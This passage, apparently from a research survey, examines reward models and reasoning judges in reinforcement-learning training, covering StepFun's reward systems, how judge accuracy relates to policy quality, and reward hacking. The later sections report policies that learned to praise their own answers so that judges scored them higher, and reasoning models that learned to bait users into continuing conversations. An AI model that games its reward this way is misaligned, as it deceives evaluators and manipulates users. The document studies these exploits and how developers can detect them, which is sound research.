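The method needs a reward that changes smoothly with the image, such as the output of a scoring model or the probability of a label token. A written rationale blocks the gradient because sampling a word is a discrete choice. Algorithms such as GRPO avoid this problem because they need only a number for each finished image.

*RewardDance* uses the probability of "yes" as a smooth generative reward of this kind, which improved both image and video generators. But its judge produced the verdict before any rationale, so the gains are not evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps.

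### Reward systems in released models

The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (January 2026) describes a 10-billion-parameter vision-language model from StepFun, a Chinese AI company. The model's reinforcement learning starts with questions that have known answers. A program checks its answers on tasks such as pointing at an object, and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, compares its other answers with the known ones. GPT-OSS-120B also rejects correct answers that rest on faulty reasoning.

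The policy then trains for 300 iterations on open-ended prompts, with rewards from a generative reward model. Stronger StepFun models write the reference answers in advance. The reward model compares each new answer with its reference, reasons about the two, and gives a fine-grained score, which reduces the problem of the reference nearly always winning.

Each iteration uses 512 prompts with eight answers each. Comparing each answer with a fixed reference takes 4,096 judgements per iteration, or about 1.2 million over the 300 iterations. Comparing every ordered pair of answers to the same prompt would take 8.6 million. Each judgement includes written reasoning, so using a fixed reference saves a great deal of computation.

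StepFun also adds penalties to limit reward hacking. The policy loses reward for mixing languages, for answering in a different language from the question, and for claiming more certainty than is justified. An answer that contains an invented reference or link gets zero reward. Other models detect these faults, so the penalties are sometimes wrong. The published benchmark scores reflect pretraining and every later stage together, so they don't isolate the effect of the judge or the penalties.

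StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (February 2026) presents a text model that uses 11 billion of its 196 billion parameters for each token. Its judge also reasons about a new answer and a fixed reference, then outputs a confidence score. A Bradley-Terry formula turns this score into the probability that the new answer wins, which becomes the reward.

A length penalty lowers the judge's confidence score before it is converted to a reward. If the score works like a logit, an answer scored 0.8 gets a reward of σ(0.8) = 0.69. If the answer is too long and loses 0.5, the reward falls to σ(0.3) = 0.57. An answer with fabricated citations, overconfident claims or inconsistent language gets a reward of zero, whereas STEP3-VL-10B gives zero only for invented references and links.

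StepFun trained this judge by reinforcement learning and added a second model, MetaRM, to check its reasoning. When the judge picks the right answer for bad reasons, MetaRM reduces its reward. In tests over 200 training steps on an internal model, the judge with MetaRM outperformed the judge without it by 0.5% to 3% on every benchmark. StepFun gives only this range, and gains at the lower end could be due to chance.

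The gain also depends on how well MetaRM recognises bad reasoning. GPT-5-mini did poorly at this task when researchers asked it directly about text critiques.

Some tasks need criteria that vary with the request. For research reports, StepFun uses a language model to mark each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. Experts often disagreed with the "partly satisfied" marks, so StepFun converts the three marks into two reward values, and reports that this made training faster.

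Developers of released models were already using different kinds of rewards in 2025. Zhang and colleagues list Seed1.5-VL and Keye-VL among the models trained with generative reward models. MiMo-VL was trained with one reward model for text-only questions and another for multimodal ones, and GLM-4.1V-Thinking with different rewards for different subjects. Seed1.5-VL and both StepFun models were trained by comparing outputs with a reference answer, so this seems to be a practical way to use a pairwise judge at scale.

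### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Yin and colleagues also trained their text model on chat prompts, using three scoring models of different sizes. All three had learned from the same preference data.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA, science (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 54.0 | 80.3 | 78.6 | 41.9 |
| 4B | 53.5 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 42.9 |
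| 8B | 61.2 | 79.4 | 79.2 | 49.0 |

The policy trained with the largest of the three reward models scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and GPQA but lowest on Arena-Hard, although AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both measure conversation. All three reward models raised the policy's conversation scores far above their starting point, so a small one was enough for most of that gain. Whether the larger one was worth the extra compute depends on the test.

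In the *BaseReward* experiment, whether the more accurate judge trained the better policy depends on the benchmark used to measure accuracy. BaseReward trained a slightly better policy than R1-Reward, and it is more accurate on VL-RewardBench but less accurate on Multimodal RewardBench. Two judges are too few to establish which benchmark better predicts policy quality.

The strong correlations in *RewardDance* and *VL-RewardBench* also came from only a few judges, and those in *VL-RewardBench* were for best-of-N selection rather than training. These results suggest that benchmark accuracy can identify a much better judge but is unreliable for choosing between judges with similar scores.

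One reason is that accuracy counts all errors equally, but some errors harm training more than others. Suppose a judge is wrong on 20% of comparisons. If the errors are random, the better output wins 80% of the time and the worse one 20%, so the gap between their average rewards falls from 1 to 0.6. Training still improves the policy, but more slowly.

If all of the errors instead favour longer answers, the judge's benchmark accuracy is the same, but every update rewards length a little and the policy's answers get longer. More of the pairs the judge compares are then the kind it gets wrong, so its accuracy during training can fall well below its benchmark score.

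Benchmark pairs also come mostly from other models, while a policy's own samples may differ from one another in smaller ways. A developer could collect human labels for pairs of the policy's outputs, some from the start of training and some from the end, and measure the judge's accuracy on both sets. Much lower accuracy on the later pairs would show that the policy had begun producing outputs that the judge can't compare reliably.

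### Reward hacking with judges that reason

Zhou and colleagues report that when they trained a generative judge for too long and then trained the policy against it for too long, the policy began to praise its own answers, and the judge rewarded the praise. The answers also got exceptionally high scores on benchmarks graded by a multimodal model, so an ordinary evaluation would have shown a large improvement.

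Comparing answers within a group does not prevent this. The first answers to contain self-praise beat those without it, so training makes self-praise more common. Once every answer contains it, it no longer affects which answer wins, but the reward does not train the policy to drop it.

This example also shows that written reasoning is not a reliable defence against reward hacking. A judge that reasons can check an answer's claim of quality against the image, but it can also repeat the claim as a point in the answer's favour. *BaseReward* and *Generative RLHF-V* compare the test results of policies trained on scores with those of policies trained on generated verdicts. Neither comparison measures how quickly a policy learns to exploit each kind of reward, so the claim that generative judges resist hacking better has little support.

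Reasoning may change how a policy exploits the judge. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) compares text models that reason before answering with text models that answer directly. The models without reasoning exploited surface features such as bullet lists, while those with reasoning learned subtler habits, such as baiting the user to continue the conversation. Such bait is harder to detect than bullet lists, which a short program can count.

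StepFun's penalties work against faults that developers already know about, so they would not have stopped self-praise unless somebody had added a rule for it. *A Survey of Generative Categories and Techniques in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) recommends confirming gains with separate judgements or task-specific tests. The self-praise result suggests that a separate judgement from another language model is weak confirmation. Tests with answer keys and comparisons by people are safer, because self-praise does not make a wrong answer match the key, and people may notice the praise.

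### Reading rationales during training

If a model that outputs only scores starts to reward self-praise, developers see higher scores but not the reason for them. A generative judge may write that an answer is "comprehensive and accurate" because the answer describes itself that way, and a developer who reads this can identify the problem. Developers can also search the written rationales for reasons that become more common during training.

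Reading a random sample of the 1.2 million judgements can be enough to find an exploit. If the exploit affects 1% of them, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one case. The exploit still has to appear in the rationale, and the reader has to recognise it.

A judge trained on verdicts alone can write reasons that had no part in its choice, so its rationale may not mention what drove the verdict. A sensible rationale is therefore weak evidence that the verdict is sound, though a suspicious one is still a good reason to investigate.

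A developer who suspects that self-praise sways the judge can remove it from an answer, leave the rest unchanged, and run the judge again. If this changes many verdicts, the praise influenced them, even if the rationales gave other reasons. The same test works on a scoring model, but without rationales the developer has fewer clues about what to remove.
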